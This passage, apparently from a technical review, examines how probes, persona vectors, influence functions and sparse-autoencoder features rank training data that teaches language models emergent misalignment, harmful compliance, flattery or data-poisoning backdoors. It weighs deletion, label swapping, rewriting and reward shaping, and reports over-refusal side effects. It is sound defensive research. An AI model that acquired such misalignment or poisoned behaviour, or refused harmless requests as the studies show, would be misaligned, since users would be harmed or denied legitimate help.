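The vector filter failed on the mathematics dataset, where a direction for "evil" has little to detect. One faulty solution, for example, doubles a number that it should have halved, and nothing in it is malicious. The filter also ignores how training on one text affects answers to another, which may explain part of the failure. But projection difference ignores this too, and it worked better on the same dataset, although less reliably than the gradient methods. Some of the failure must therefore come from leaving out the model's own answers. Problems differ in their topics and wording, which may have hidden the small difference between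 a right solution and a wrong one.

The methods also disagreed about which examples mattered. The two gradient methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 with each other, except on medical advice. The three methods that use a direction nearly always agreed more closely with one another than the vector filter and projection difference did with ordinary influence functions. Because these three methods share the same direction, an error in it would push all their rankings the same way, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the rankings are right.

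Using a concept as the target seemed to reduce the effect of incidental wording. In one test case, the model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the dictionary features they activated. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while concept influence favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The group labels came from automatic descriptions, which are often wrong, but retraining also supported concept influence, since removing whole groups changed the evil score more when concept influence had ranked them.

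The last experiment used OASST1, the volunteers' conversations on which the vector filter did best. About 2–3% of them are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Kowal and colleagues then trained on only the examples that each method ranked safest. Concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, though within the margin of error, and better when more than 10% was kept. All these differences are small, since even training on all the conversations raised the evil score by less than 2 points out of 100. Any small subset also contains fewer toxic conversations, so the fair comparison is with a random subset of the same size.

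None of these experiments varied the quality of the direction. Researchers could test the angle formula directly by mixing a persona vector with a perpendicular direction in known proportions, ranking the examples with each mixture and retraining, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### An early test with images

Researchers combined probes with data attribution in image models before anyone did so in language models. In 2023, Konz and colleagues trained 20 image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and fitted a probe to each. They used TRAK, which approximates influence with compressed gradients from several models, to estimate how much each training image affected the probes' predictions.

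TRAK requires a correct label for every image, and Konz and colleagues used one of the probes to supply these labels. An error in that probe could therefore enter the calculation twice, through the target and through the labels.

They also fitted sparse probes, which can use only a few entries of the activation. For the concept "snake", the top-ranked images differed between the sparse and ordinary probes. With the sparse probes, nearly all the images at both ends of the ranking had a honeycomb texture that looks like snake scales. The concept, network and layer were the same, but the new direction apparently followed the texture more than the animal. The sparse probes were also less accurate, which might have served as a warning of this problem.

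Konz and colleagues' main result was that removing the 10,000 top-ranked images left the concepts in place, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The training set contained only about 2,200 snake images, so they may have removed all of them. However, they fitted the new probes to the original snake images, including any they had removed from the network's training. A network that has learned general shapes and textures from other animals may well separate snakes from everything else without having seen one. The test therefore measured whether a probe could still find the concept, not whether the network had learned it from those images.

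Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the induction heads' behaviour directly. They still found that removing the most influential examples only delayed the heads, which eventually became about as strong as those in the other models. This fits Konz and colleagues' conclusion that a network learns a concept from many examples.

### Influence through sparse features

Another way to reduce the dependence on one fitted direction is to compute influence for many dictionary features at once. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, inserted a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of two small language models that they had fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. The target is the loss on a test answer, so nobody has to choose a concept direction. The features serve to divide up each training example's influence. For a feature with score rⱼ on the training example,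 its share is

Iⱼ = −rⱼ · ∂/∂rⱼ [∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)]

where the derivative measures how the expression in brackets would change if the feature were slightly more active. A feature with a score of zero gets no influence. Computing each feature's share separately would take thousands of passes through the model, but Yu and colleagues rearranged the derivatives so that a single backward pass gives all of them.

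One argument is that influence estimates for individual words are unreliable because neighbouring words are strongly related, and that features overlap less. In one of the models tested, the average similarity between pairs of dimensions was 0.824 in the ordinary activations and 0.008 among the features. The share of nearly perpendicular pairs was 2% in the activations and 98.7% among the features.

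Less overlap between features makes their contributions easier to tell apart, but it doesn't ensure that each feature represents the right concept. A flattery feature that misses compliments on poems would still assign them no influence. Two perpendicular features can also have strongly correlated influences if the same documents affect both. Yu and colleagues caution that a feature may mix several concepts and a concept may be spread over several features.

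The ranking was tested by switching off the most influential features and checking whether the model's answers changed. Switching off 50 to 100 of them changed the answers much more than switching off the same number chosen at random, by how strongly they were active, or by how often they were active. Keeping only the most influential features also preserved more of the original answers than keeping features chosen in those other ways.

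The method still relies on one of the shortcuts. To save time, Yu and colleagues first compared gradients without accounting for curvature and kept only the 1–10% of training examples that scored highest for each test question. Later steps can't recover an important example that this one discards. They also didn't compare their method with standard training data attribution methods. Switching off features in a finished model doesn't show what would happen if developers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained it.

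## How do wrong scores become wrong removals?

An error can change a probe's score by a little or a lot, but a filter either keeps a document in the training data or removes it. Whether the error changes that decision depends on the removal rule and on how close the document's score was to the cut-off.

### Two removal rules

A filter can remove every document that scores above a fixed threshold. Rathi and Radford did this, using the threshold with the best F1 score. A filter can also rank the documents by score and remove the top few per cent, or a set number, as Goodfire did with its 30,000 preference pairs.

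The same error can affect one rule and not the other. Suppose a probe scores every document in a new collection half a unit too high because the texts are unusually formal. A threshold removes more documents than the developer intended, but a top share removes the same documents as it would without the error, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the new collection instead contains less of the concept, a threshold removes fewer documents, while a top share removes as many as before, so it also removes harmless ones.

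Under either rule, scoring errors most easily change the decision for documents near the cutoff. With a threshold of 2.00, the filter removes a document that scores 2.01 and keeps one that scores 1.99, so an error of 0.02 can reverse the decision. A document that scores 4.00 would need an error a hundred times as large. Many documents can lie close to the cutoff. If the scores of 100,000 documents follow a normal distribution and the threshold removes the top 10%, lowering it by a tenth of a standard deviation removes about 1,870 more documents, an increase of 19%. Two probes can also disagree about many documents even when their scores are very similar. If their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, only 69% of the documents in one probe's top 10% would also be in the other's.

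As in Goodfire's experiment, the amount of data removed can change which method looks better. When Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of related examples, concept influence found more of the harmful examples than ordinary influence functions did, but only after they had removed more than half of the data.

### Rare concepts

In the running example, 4,900 of the 6,700 flagged documents are harmless, so 73% of the deletions would be mistakes. Now suppose the concept is ten times rarer, with only 200 documents expressing it, and the probe still flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest.

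| | 2,000 harmful documents | 200 harmful documents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 1,800 | 180 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,900 | 4,990 |
| Share of removals that are harmless | 73% | 97% |
| Harmful documents left | 200 | 20 |

The number of harmless documents lost hardly changes, but the developer gets a tenth of the benefit for it. If π is the share of harmful documents in the collection, r the recall and f the share of harmless documents that the probe flags, then

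precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the removals to be right, the false positive rate f has to equal rπ/(1 − π), which is 1.8% when 2% of the documents are harmful and 0.18% when 0.2% are. The required rate falls roughly in proportion to how rare the concept is.

Removing a fixed share of the top-scoring documents also causes wrong removals when the concept is rare, however good the probe is. If the developer always removes 6,700 documents and only 200 are harmful, at least 6,500 removals are wrong. With a perfect probe, a suitable score threshold would remove only the 200 harmful documents.

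### Concepts that come in degrees

Most texts are somewhat flattering. For a concept that comes in degrees like this, what matters is how much of it the removed documents contain on average.

Let X be the true amount and W the score, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If they are jointly normal, documents with a score of w have an average true amount of ρw. The average score among the top share q is φ(z)/q, where z is the cut-off and φ is the height of the standard normal curve there. For the top 10%, z is 1.282 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average score is 1.755. The average true amount is therefore

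average of X in the top 10% by score = 1.755ρ

| Correlation ρ | Average true amount in the top 10% | Share of the true top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.76 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 22% |

With classical noise, a score's correlation with the truth, ρ, is the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.77, so the removed documents average 1.36 standard deviations above the mean on the concept. For the probe that partly tracked formality, the average would be only about 0.9.

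The top-scoring documents contain less of the concept, on average, than their scores suggest, because their high scores tend to come partly from the concept and partly from positive errors. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.6, a document that scores 3 units above average contains, on average, 1.8 units more of the concept than an average document, and the other 1.2 units are error. A second measurement with independent errors would typically give that document a lower score.

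Under the normal model, documents with higher scores contain more of the concept on average, even at the extremes. This can fail if the probe makes enormous errors on a few documents. For example, if one document in a thousand is garbled text that the probe scores very highly, the top 0.1% may be almost entirely garbled text. A developer who reads only the highest-scoring documents would then think the probe is worse than it is.

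Filters that keep the documents with the best scores raise similar concerns. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that filtering web text very aggressively for quality made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks, and suggests that this is because strong selection on a proxy harms the real objective. Regression to the mean can't fully explain the decline, because in the normal model stricter selection always raises the average true quality. For example, keeping the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises it from 1.755ρ to 2.665ρ. The decline requires something else, such as a score that stops tracking quality at the extremes, or a loss of variety in the remaining text.

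### A test with known bad documents

Rosser and Lee's risky-finance experiment shows how removing different documents affects a retrained model. They ran it to check that the methods worked at all before trying, mostly without success, to filter out broader habits such as bold formatting. Each method removed 6,000 of the 12,000 documents. Because the mixture contained exactly 6,000 bad documents, the number of harmless documents each method removed equaled the number of bad ones it missed. Developers who don't know how many bad documents they have can't match the number they remove to it.

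| Method | Bad documents removed | Bad documents left | Recall | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 1,942 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 97.3% | 0.00% |
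| True source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each document and scored it against a rubric. The activation method measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each document, then compared that change with the change on questions that elicit the behaviour.

Methods with higher recall mostly left less misalignment, but EK-FAC had higher recall than the activation method and left twice as much. It also did little better than random removal, although it removed 1,230 more bad documents than random removal did. If misalignment were proportional to the total harm of the bad documents left in the data, those that EK-FAC missed would have to be 2.2 times as harmful, on average, as those that the activation method missed. The relationship isn't proportional, since random removal took out half the bad documents but only a quarter of the misalignment.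 This should affect the comparison only slightly, though, because EK-FAC and the activation method left similar numbers of bad documents.

Other experiments confirm that bad documents can differ this much. Paulo and colleagues sorted their bad career advice by estimated influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. In their mixture of good and bad advice, the fifth that WildGuard ranked most harmful was all bad advice, compared with 96% of the fifth that EK-FAC ranked highest, but removing EK-FAC's fifth left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's.

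EK-FAC had opposite weaknesses in the two studies. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, it found fewer bad documents, but the ones it found were more harmful, as they should be with an influence estimate. In the risky-finance test, it found more bad documents than the activation method, but they were apparently less harmful. Either its influence estimates were poor in that test, or chance produced part of the gap.

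### Could the gap be chance?

Chance can affect the results through both the answers the model happened to give and how the training run happened to turn out. Rosser and Lee collected 100 answers to each of eight questions, or about 800 per model. If the answers are independent, the gap of 6.0 points between the two methods has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so random variation in the answers is very unlikely to explain it. EK-FAC's advantage of 1.8 points over random removal is well within the range of chance.

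Variation between training runs is harder to rule out because Rosser and Lee report no repeated runs. Suppose the misalignment rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs that differ only in random seed. Two equally good methods would then differ by 6 points or more about one time in six. Training twelve models for each method, as Paulo and colleagues did, would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.2 points, which would largely settle whether variation between runs explains a difference of that size.

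Some evidence suggests that the variation can be large. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. They also criticise tests with few questions. In the original study of emergent misalignment, eight questions selected after the fact gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%. A small set of questions can exaggerate an effect, and perhaps also the gap between two filters.

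Other evidence suggests noise plays a smaller part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the training data better and was also better aligned. The largest difference within such a pair shrank as they evaluated more answers, so much of it came from small test samples rather than training. However, these runs differed in their schedules, not their seeds or documents.

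*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If so, the documents that EK-FAC missed may have been more harmful because of something superficial, such as their format, rather than because they gave worse advice. The gap would then be real but hard to reproduce with other data. We can't tell from the existing results which explanation is right, so they are a good reason to retrain before trusting a recall figure, but weak evidence about which of the two methods is better.

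### When a few misses are enough

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples that teach a model a false association. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for collections of images with captions. The filter checks how each image and its caption relate to similar examples in the collection, and doesn't use a concept probe. It ranks the examples in several ways and removes those near the top of several rankings. It also chooses how much to remove, without requiring the amount of poison as an input.

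Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. For one attack, ToxicTextCLIP, it removed 91% of the poisoned examples. When Li and colleagues deleted only those examples, the remaining 9% were enough to keep the attack's success rate at 79%, compared with 81% without any filtering. Deleting all the poisoned examples reduced it to 1.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop from 79% to 1.6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

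Removing too little data can waste the effort in the same way. In a test where 20% of the data was poisoned, removing a fixed 5% left the attack with a 97.6% success rate. The adaptive rule removed about 20% and reduced that rate to 4%.

### Removals from clean data

A filter can also remove a lot of data when there is no poison to find. When Li and colleagues ran their filter on collections without any planted poison, it wrongly deleted between 5% and 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixture.

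Wrong removals happen partly because the filter always removes something. It looks for a cutoff that separates a suspicious group from the rest, and if no cutoff qualifies, it removes the smallest share it has tested. The rankings are also relative, so an example can look suspicious only because of the other examples it is ranked against. The filter removed 5% of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, when CC3M was the only dataset, but 41% of it in the mixture. In the same mixture, it removed only 6% of the validation set of COCO, another image collection. Such uneven removal changes the make-up of the training data as well as its size.

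Probes have the same weakness under a top-share rule, which always removes a fixed share of the documents. A threshold doesn't fully protect against it. The probe in the running example would flag 5,000 documents in a clean collection of 100,000, and developers couldn't tell from the count alone that all of them were harmless. Developers can measure the false positive rate directly by running the filter on data they know to be clean, but that data must resemble the real collection, as the CC3M result shows.

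### Weighing the two mistakes

Whether to remove a document depends on how likely it is to be bad and on how costly each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the document is bad, H the harm of keeping a bad document and C the cost of losing a good one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of pH, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Removal is better when pH is larger, which means when

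p > C / (C + H)

If keeping a bad document does nine times as much harm (H) as losing a good one (C), developers should remove any document with more than a 10% chance of being bad. A filter with low precision can therefore be justified when bad documents are harmful enough. In the running example, removing all the flagged documents is better than removing none if H is more than 2.7 times C. If the concept is ten times rarer, H has to be almost 28 times C.

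A threshold can be too low even when the average precision of the flagged documents is above the limit for removal. Suppose the 3,000 lowest-scoring documents among the 6,700 flagged include only 150 harmful ones, or 5%, while the other 3,700 include 1,650, or 45%. If H is nine times C, the limit is 10%. The average precision of 27% is above it, but the lower group is below it. Keeping those 3,000 documents retains 2,850 harmless ones and 150 harmful ones, a net gain of 2,850C − 150H, or 1,500C. The right threshold is the score at which p, rather than the average precision, crosses the limit.

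Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score also implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a bad item than to remove a good one, even if nobody states it. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all bad items. If an item has probability p of being bad, flagging it adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is greater than F1/2. The final token classifier of Rathi and Radford had an F1 of 0.894 on test data, which implies a threshold of about 0.45. That threshold treats a missed medical token as only 1.2 times as bad as a wrongly removed one. For dangerous knowledge, many developers would choose a much higher ratio and therefore a lower threshold.

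Rathi and Radford tested the effect of lowering the threshold by removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. More aggressive filtering made models worse at medicine but also at everything else, though larger models made better use of the text that remained. When the filter removed tokens instead of whole documents, models stayed better at biology for the same loss of medical ability, because a wrong flag removed only a few words. When they flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had a smaller additional effect.

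The cost rule only works if p is a real probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the documents given a probability of 30% are bad. A dot product is not a probability, and a logistic regression that was calibrated on its own examples can be poorly calibrated on other documents. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples gives a document a 90% probability of being bad, or odds of 9 to 1. In a collection where 2% of documents are bad, the developer has to multiply those odds by 2/98, which gives a probability of about 16%. If only 0.2% are bad, the probability is about 1.8%. If the limit for removal is 10%, the developer should remove the document from the first collection and keep it in the second, although its text and score are the same.

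This correction assumes that good and bad documents each have the same spread of scores in the collection as in the training examples. Synthetic examples at the extremes of a concept break that assumption, so developers need to calibrate the scores on documents from the collection with checked labels.

The rule also assumes that H is the same for every bad document and that the harms add up. Influence estimates could help with the first assumption by giving each document its own H. The second assumption is a more serious problem. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as the full dataset. When so few examples are enough, removing any one bad document achieves almost nothing until nearly all the others are gone. A filter that looks worthwhile when each document is judged separately may therefore leave the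 model's behaviour unchanged, so developers have to compare whole sets of removals by retraining.

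## Is it safer to delete, relabel, rewrite or reweight what a probe flags?

Developers can delete a flagged document so that it doesn't affect the model, or they can change what it teaches. In preference data, they can swap the labels so that the rejected response becomes the accepted one. In other fine-tuning data, they can keep the prompt and write a new response. They can also keep every document and change how much each one counts in training. When the probe is wrong, some of these options do much more damage than others.

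### A toy model of wrong flags

Suppose each preference pair pushes the model either towards a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, or away from it, and all the pushes are equally strong. Each pair then counts as +1 or −1, and we assume the behaviour depends on the sum. Let p be the probe's precision, the share of flagged pairs that push towards the behaviour. The rest push away from it, so the average flagged pair contributes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Deleting a flagged pair therefore subtracts 2p − 1 from the sum on average. Swapping its labels subtracts twice as much, because it reverses the push instead of removing it.

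If developers rewrite every flagged pair so that it pushes away from the behaviour, the correctly flagged pairs go from +1 to −1 and the wrongly flagged ones stay at −1. The average change is −2p, where p is the fraction of flagged pairs that are correctly flagged, so it is never toward the behaviour.

| Precision | Delete | Swap labels | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| 75% | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
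| 40% | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When the probe's precision is below 50%, deleting the flagged pairs makes the behaviour stronger, and swapping them strengthens it twice as much. If a pair's weight changes from 1 to w, the sum changes by (w − 1)(2p − 1) per flagged pair, where p is the precision, w = 0 is deletion and w = −1 is swapping. Other weights change the size of the effect but not the 50% threshold.

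Wrongly flagged pairs are often unrelated to the behaviour. Deletion then changes the sum by −p and swapping changes it by −2p, so neither strengthens the behaviour, but the side effects differ. Deleting a pair about a maths problem loses little if thousands of similar pairs remain. Swapping its labels trains the model to prefer the worse solution, and rewriting it as a refusal teaches the model to refuse harmless questions.

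Swapping has an advantage over deletion when the probe misses many pairs but is rarely wrong about those it flags. Suppose 2,000 pairs push towards the behaviour and the probe finds 1,200 of them, with no wrong flags. Deletion leaves the 800 missed pairs pushing towards the behaviour. Swapping leaves them too, but the 1,200 swapped pairs now push against it and more than cancel them, for a sum of −400.

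### Deleting and swapping in OLMo 2

Goodfire tried both on the preference data of OLMo 2 7B. To build the probe, it had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. It kept the 150 requests that OLMo complied with only after preference training and only with the formatting instruction. Goodfire then added the resulting direction to the activations of the model from before preference training, which began to comply with harmful requests, but only those with a formatting instruction. The direction therefore affected the behaviour Goodfire was studying.

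In the five training pairs with the highest scores, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In the five with the lowest scores, the reverse was true. The probe scored the difference between the two responses, so pairs that encouraged the behaviour and pairs that discouraged it were at opposite ends of the ranking. Most of the wrongly flagged pairs near the top were therefore probably unrelated to the behaviour rather than opposed to it. A probe that scored only the prompts would have mixed the pairs that encouraged the behaviour with those that discouraged it, since both involve similar requests.

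| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 | 63% | No noticeable change in maths or instruction following |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 | 78% | Small drop in maths |
| Delete every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

In the toy model, swapping has twice the effect of deletion. That was impossible here, because twice deletion's 63% is more than 100%. Each further fall in the sum must reduce the rate of harmful responses by less, so we can't infer the probe's precision from the ratio of the two results. Maths performance dropped further the more pairs Goodfire swapped, as the toy model predicts if some flagged pairs were unrelated to harmful requests.

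Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, according to the study's appendix, although the main text says filtering did no harm on this test. One of the five top-ranked pairs may help explain the increase, because its accepted response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would want a model to write.

The language model judge and the gradient method did better than the probe when Goodfire deleted the fewest pairs, but scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

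Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabeled from the start. This is plausible given how the dataset was built. Its developers collected responses from a pool of 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, accepted the highest-graded one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. A grader that rewards following instructions could grade a harmful answer that keeps to a word limit above a refusal.

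### Deleting whole sources

The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing source models instead of individual pairs. For each of the 20 models, Goodfire calculated what share of its accepted responses was among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then deleted every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. If all 20 models had supplied equally many responses, this would have removed about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for deleting the top 30,000 pairs, so the fair comparison is with deleting four models at random.

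Deleting whole sources can help with missed pairs, because a harmful pair is removed even if its own score is low. It may not solve the problem of noisy scores, even though errors in individual scores should cancel out over thousands of responses. Goodfire deleted sources using four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. Two of the rankings came from the same judge with different instructions. The other two came from the same 150 examples, but one used the average direction and the other used each pair's highest similarity to any single example. The highest-similarity ranking produced the most effective set.

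Chance can't easily explain the disagreement. On average, each source had 150 responses among the top 3,000, and a count of that size varies by only about 8% by chance. Errors that all the responses from one source share are a more likely cause. A model that writes in an unusually lively style, for example, might get high scores for all its responses. If σ² is the variance of the errors specific to single responses and τ² the variance of the errors that a source's responses share, then the error in the average of n responses has variance

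τ² + σ²/n

With 18,900 responses per source, σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is only about 0.00005. If the sources' true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability of the measured averages is about 50%, and scoring more responses can't raise it above 50%.

The disagreement may also be less serious than it sounds. Two different sets can share three of their four models, and if the fourth and fifth sources are almost equally harmful, it matters little which one is included. The rankings also measured somewhat different things. But developers with only one ranking would have had no sign that another would produce a different set.

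*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies social reasoning by applying a similar idea to pretraining text. Its companion page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), shows influence scores averaged over 576 groups of documents, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. Averages like these have the same weakness if the scores are wrong in the same way for a whole format.

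### The same intervention with different classifiers

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) later compared several interventions on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for OLMo 3. The study first used a sparse autoencoder to predict what models would learn from the data. It grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters, which reduces the problem of one concept being split over many features. It also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the content of both responses, ignoring which one was accepted. Within each group, it then tested whether a feature cluster was more common in accepted responses than in rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.

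Bhalla and colleagues repeated the calculation on the odd-numbered and the even-numbered pairs, and kept only effects with the same sign in both halves. This check is lenient, because a combination with no real effect still passes half the time. With 814 × 512, or nearly 417,000, combinations, around 200,000 could pass by luck. They therefore ranked the effects by the smaller of the two halves' estimates, which is stricter. Neither step can detect an error that both halves share, such as a feature cluster with the wrong description.

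The predictions explained 90% of the variance in how much the feature clusters changed after training (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompts. These prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues used the same dictionary to predict and measure the changes, so the results show that feature activity is predictable, but not that the features' descriptions are right.

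Training on Dolci made models comply with more harmful requests, as predicted. Ai2 (2026) traced part of the increase to pairs whose accepted response encouraged compliance, the same pattern as in OLMo 2.

They then tried to prevent unwanted changes, either by filtering whole pairs or single tokens, or by changing the training itself. One such change, reward shaping, subtracts a multiple λ of the concept score from the reward. Let Δ be the accepted response's score minus the rejected one's. If the correction λΔ goes inside the usual preference loss, then at the start of training each pair has a relative weight of

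2 / (1 + e^(λΔ))

With λΔ = 2, a pair counts for 24% of its normal weight, and with λΔ = −2 it counts for 176%. Reward shaping therefore reweights pairs gradually, with no cut-off, so a small error in a score changes the weight only slightly. But it applies the direction to every pair, so a wrong direction affects the whole dataset.

The clearest test was on formatting, because a simple text search can count bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and measured all five. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, but the results depended heavily on the classifier. Filtering tokens with a linear probe for one kind of formatting also made the others rarer, so the probe had apparently learned a general direction for style. The same probes performed poorly in reward shaping. Dictionary features had fewer side effects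 but reduced the targeted formatting less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains both results: a feature for bold type in one context doesn't respond to tables, but it also misses bold type in other contexts.

In another experiment, they rewrote about 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as formality and overconfidence. Difference-of-means directions detected these traits with AUCs of 0.97 or higher, but token filtering was still unreliable for all of them except a habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on specific words. Formality is spread across a whole response, so removing the highest-scoring words leaves much of it behind.

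In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently improved refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning what the flagged pairs teach, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can push the model further in the opposite direction.

Behaviours tied to a narrow context were harder to change. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them, including flattery in answers to physics questions and invented web links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. For one kind of fan fiction, the model still learned some of the behaviour after they used a text search to find and delete matching examples. They suggest it learned from related examples that remained. Goodfire's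 *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, proposes rewriting selected data as a next step.

### Rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion, double weighting and rewriting on the same examples. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to estimate how much each of 64,000 fine-tuning examples influenced abstention. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it.

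Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way and weren't reliably better than those of doing the same to random examples. Rewriting had much larger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model abstained on after Luo and colleagues replaced the selected training responses with short statements that the question couldn't be answered.

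| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest influence | Lowest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples at either end of the ranking increased abstention in every model. An influence estimate can therefore have the wrong sign and still be useful for rewriting, as long as it finds relevant examples. With deletion, a wrong sign would lead developers to remove the examples that teach the behaviour they want. Rewriting also made the models less precise, as they declined more questions that they should have answered.

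Deletion has weak effects on some datasets, but not all. Misalignment did change when Paulo and colleagues deleted the most or least influential fifth of their bad career advice. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant made almost no difference. But they removed a much larger share of a much narrower dataset than Luo and colleagues, who deleted 2.5% of a broad mixture in which other examples could easily teach the same thing. Deleting up to 5% didn't give consistent results either, whereas rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect.

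Luo and colleagues also used a linear probe for unanswerable questions to select examples. When they rewrote the responses to discourage abstention, the probe's selection worked about as well as influence-based selection, although its advantage early in training faded. When they rewrote the responses to encourage abstention, the probe's selection added little, probably because many of the highest-scoring examples already had abstaining responses and the rewrites taught the model nothing new. The probe selected examples on the right topic, but its score didn't measure how much a new response would change.

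The pattern was similar for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On one set of harmful prompts, the safety score was 0.792 without any change, and it stayed between 0.763 and 0.793 after every version of deletion and double weighting. Rewriting the most influential examples as refusals raised it to 0.880, while rewriting random ones gave 0.795. But rewriting the influential examples as refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, which Luo and colleagues use to measure wrong refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.252 too, so the fall may not be due to wrong refusals alone.

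### Matching the intervention to the error

Which intervention is safest depends on the kind of mistake the probe makes.

| Probe error | Delete | Swap labels | Rewrite | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags unrelated examples | Wastes them | Teaches the worse response | Can teach wrong refusals | Changes their weight |
| Flags examples that oppose the behaviour | Backfires below 50% precision | Backfires twice as much | Still pushes the right way | Weakens useful examples |
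| Misses examples that cause the behaviour | Leaves their effect | Can offset it | Can offset it | Can offset it |
| Follows too broad a direction | Removes related behaviours too | Reverses related lessons | Replaces related lessons | Suppresses related behaviours |

Only some of these entries have experimental support. The experiments on formatting show what a broad direction does in filtering, and OLMo 2's drop in maths fits the entry for swapping unrelated pairs. The entries for examples that oppose the behaviour come from the toy model. Nobody seems to have added known errors to a probe's flags and then compared all four interventions by retraining.

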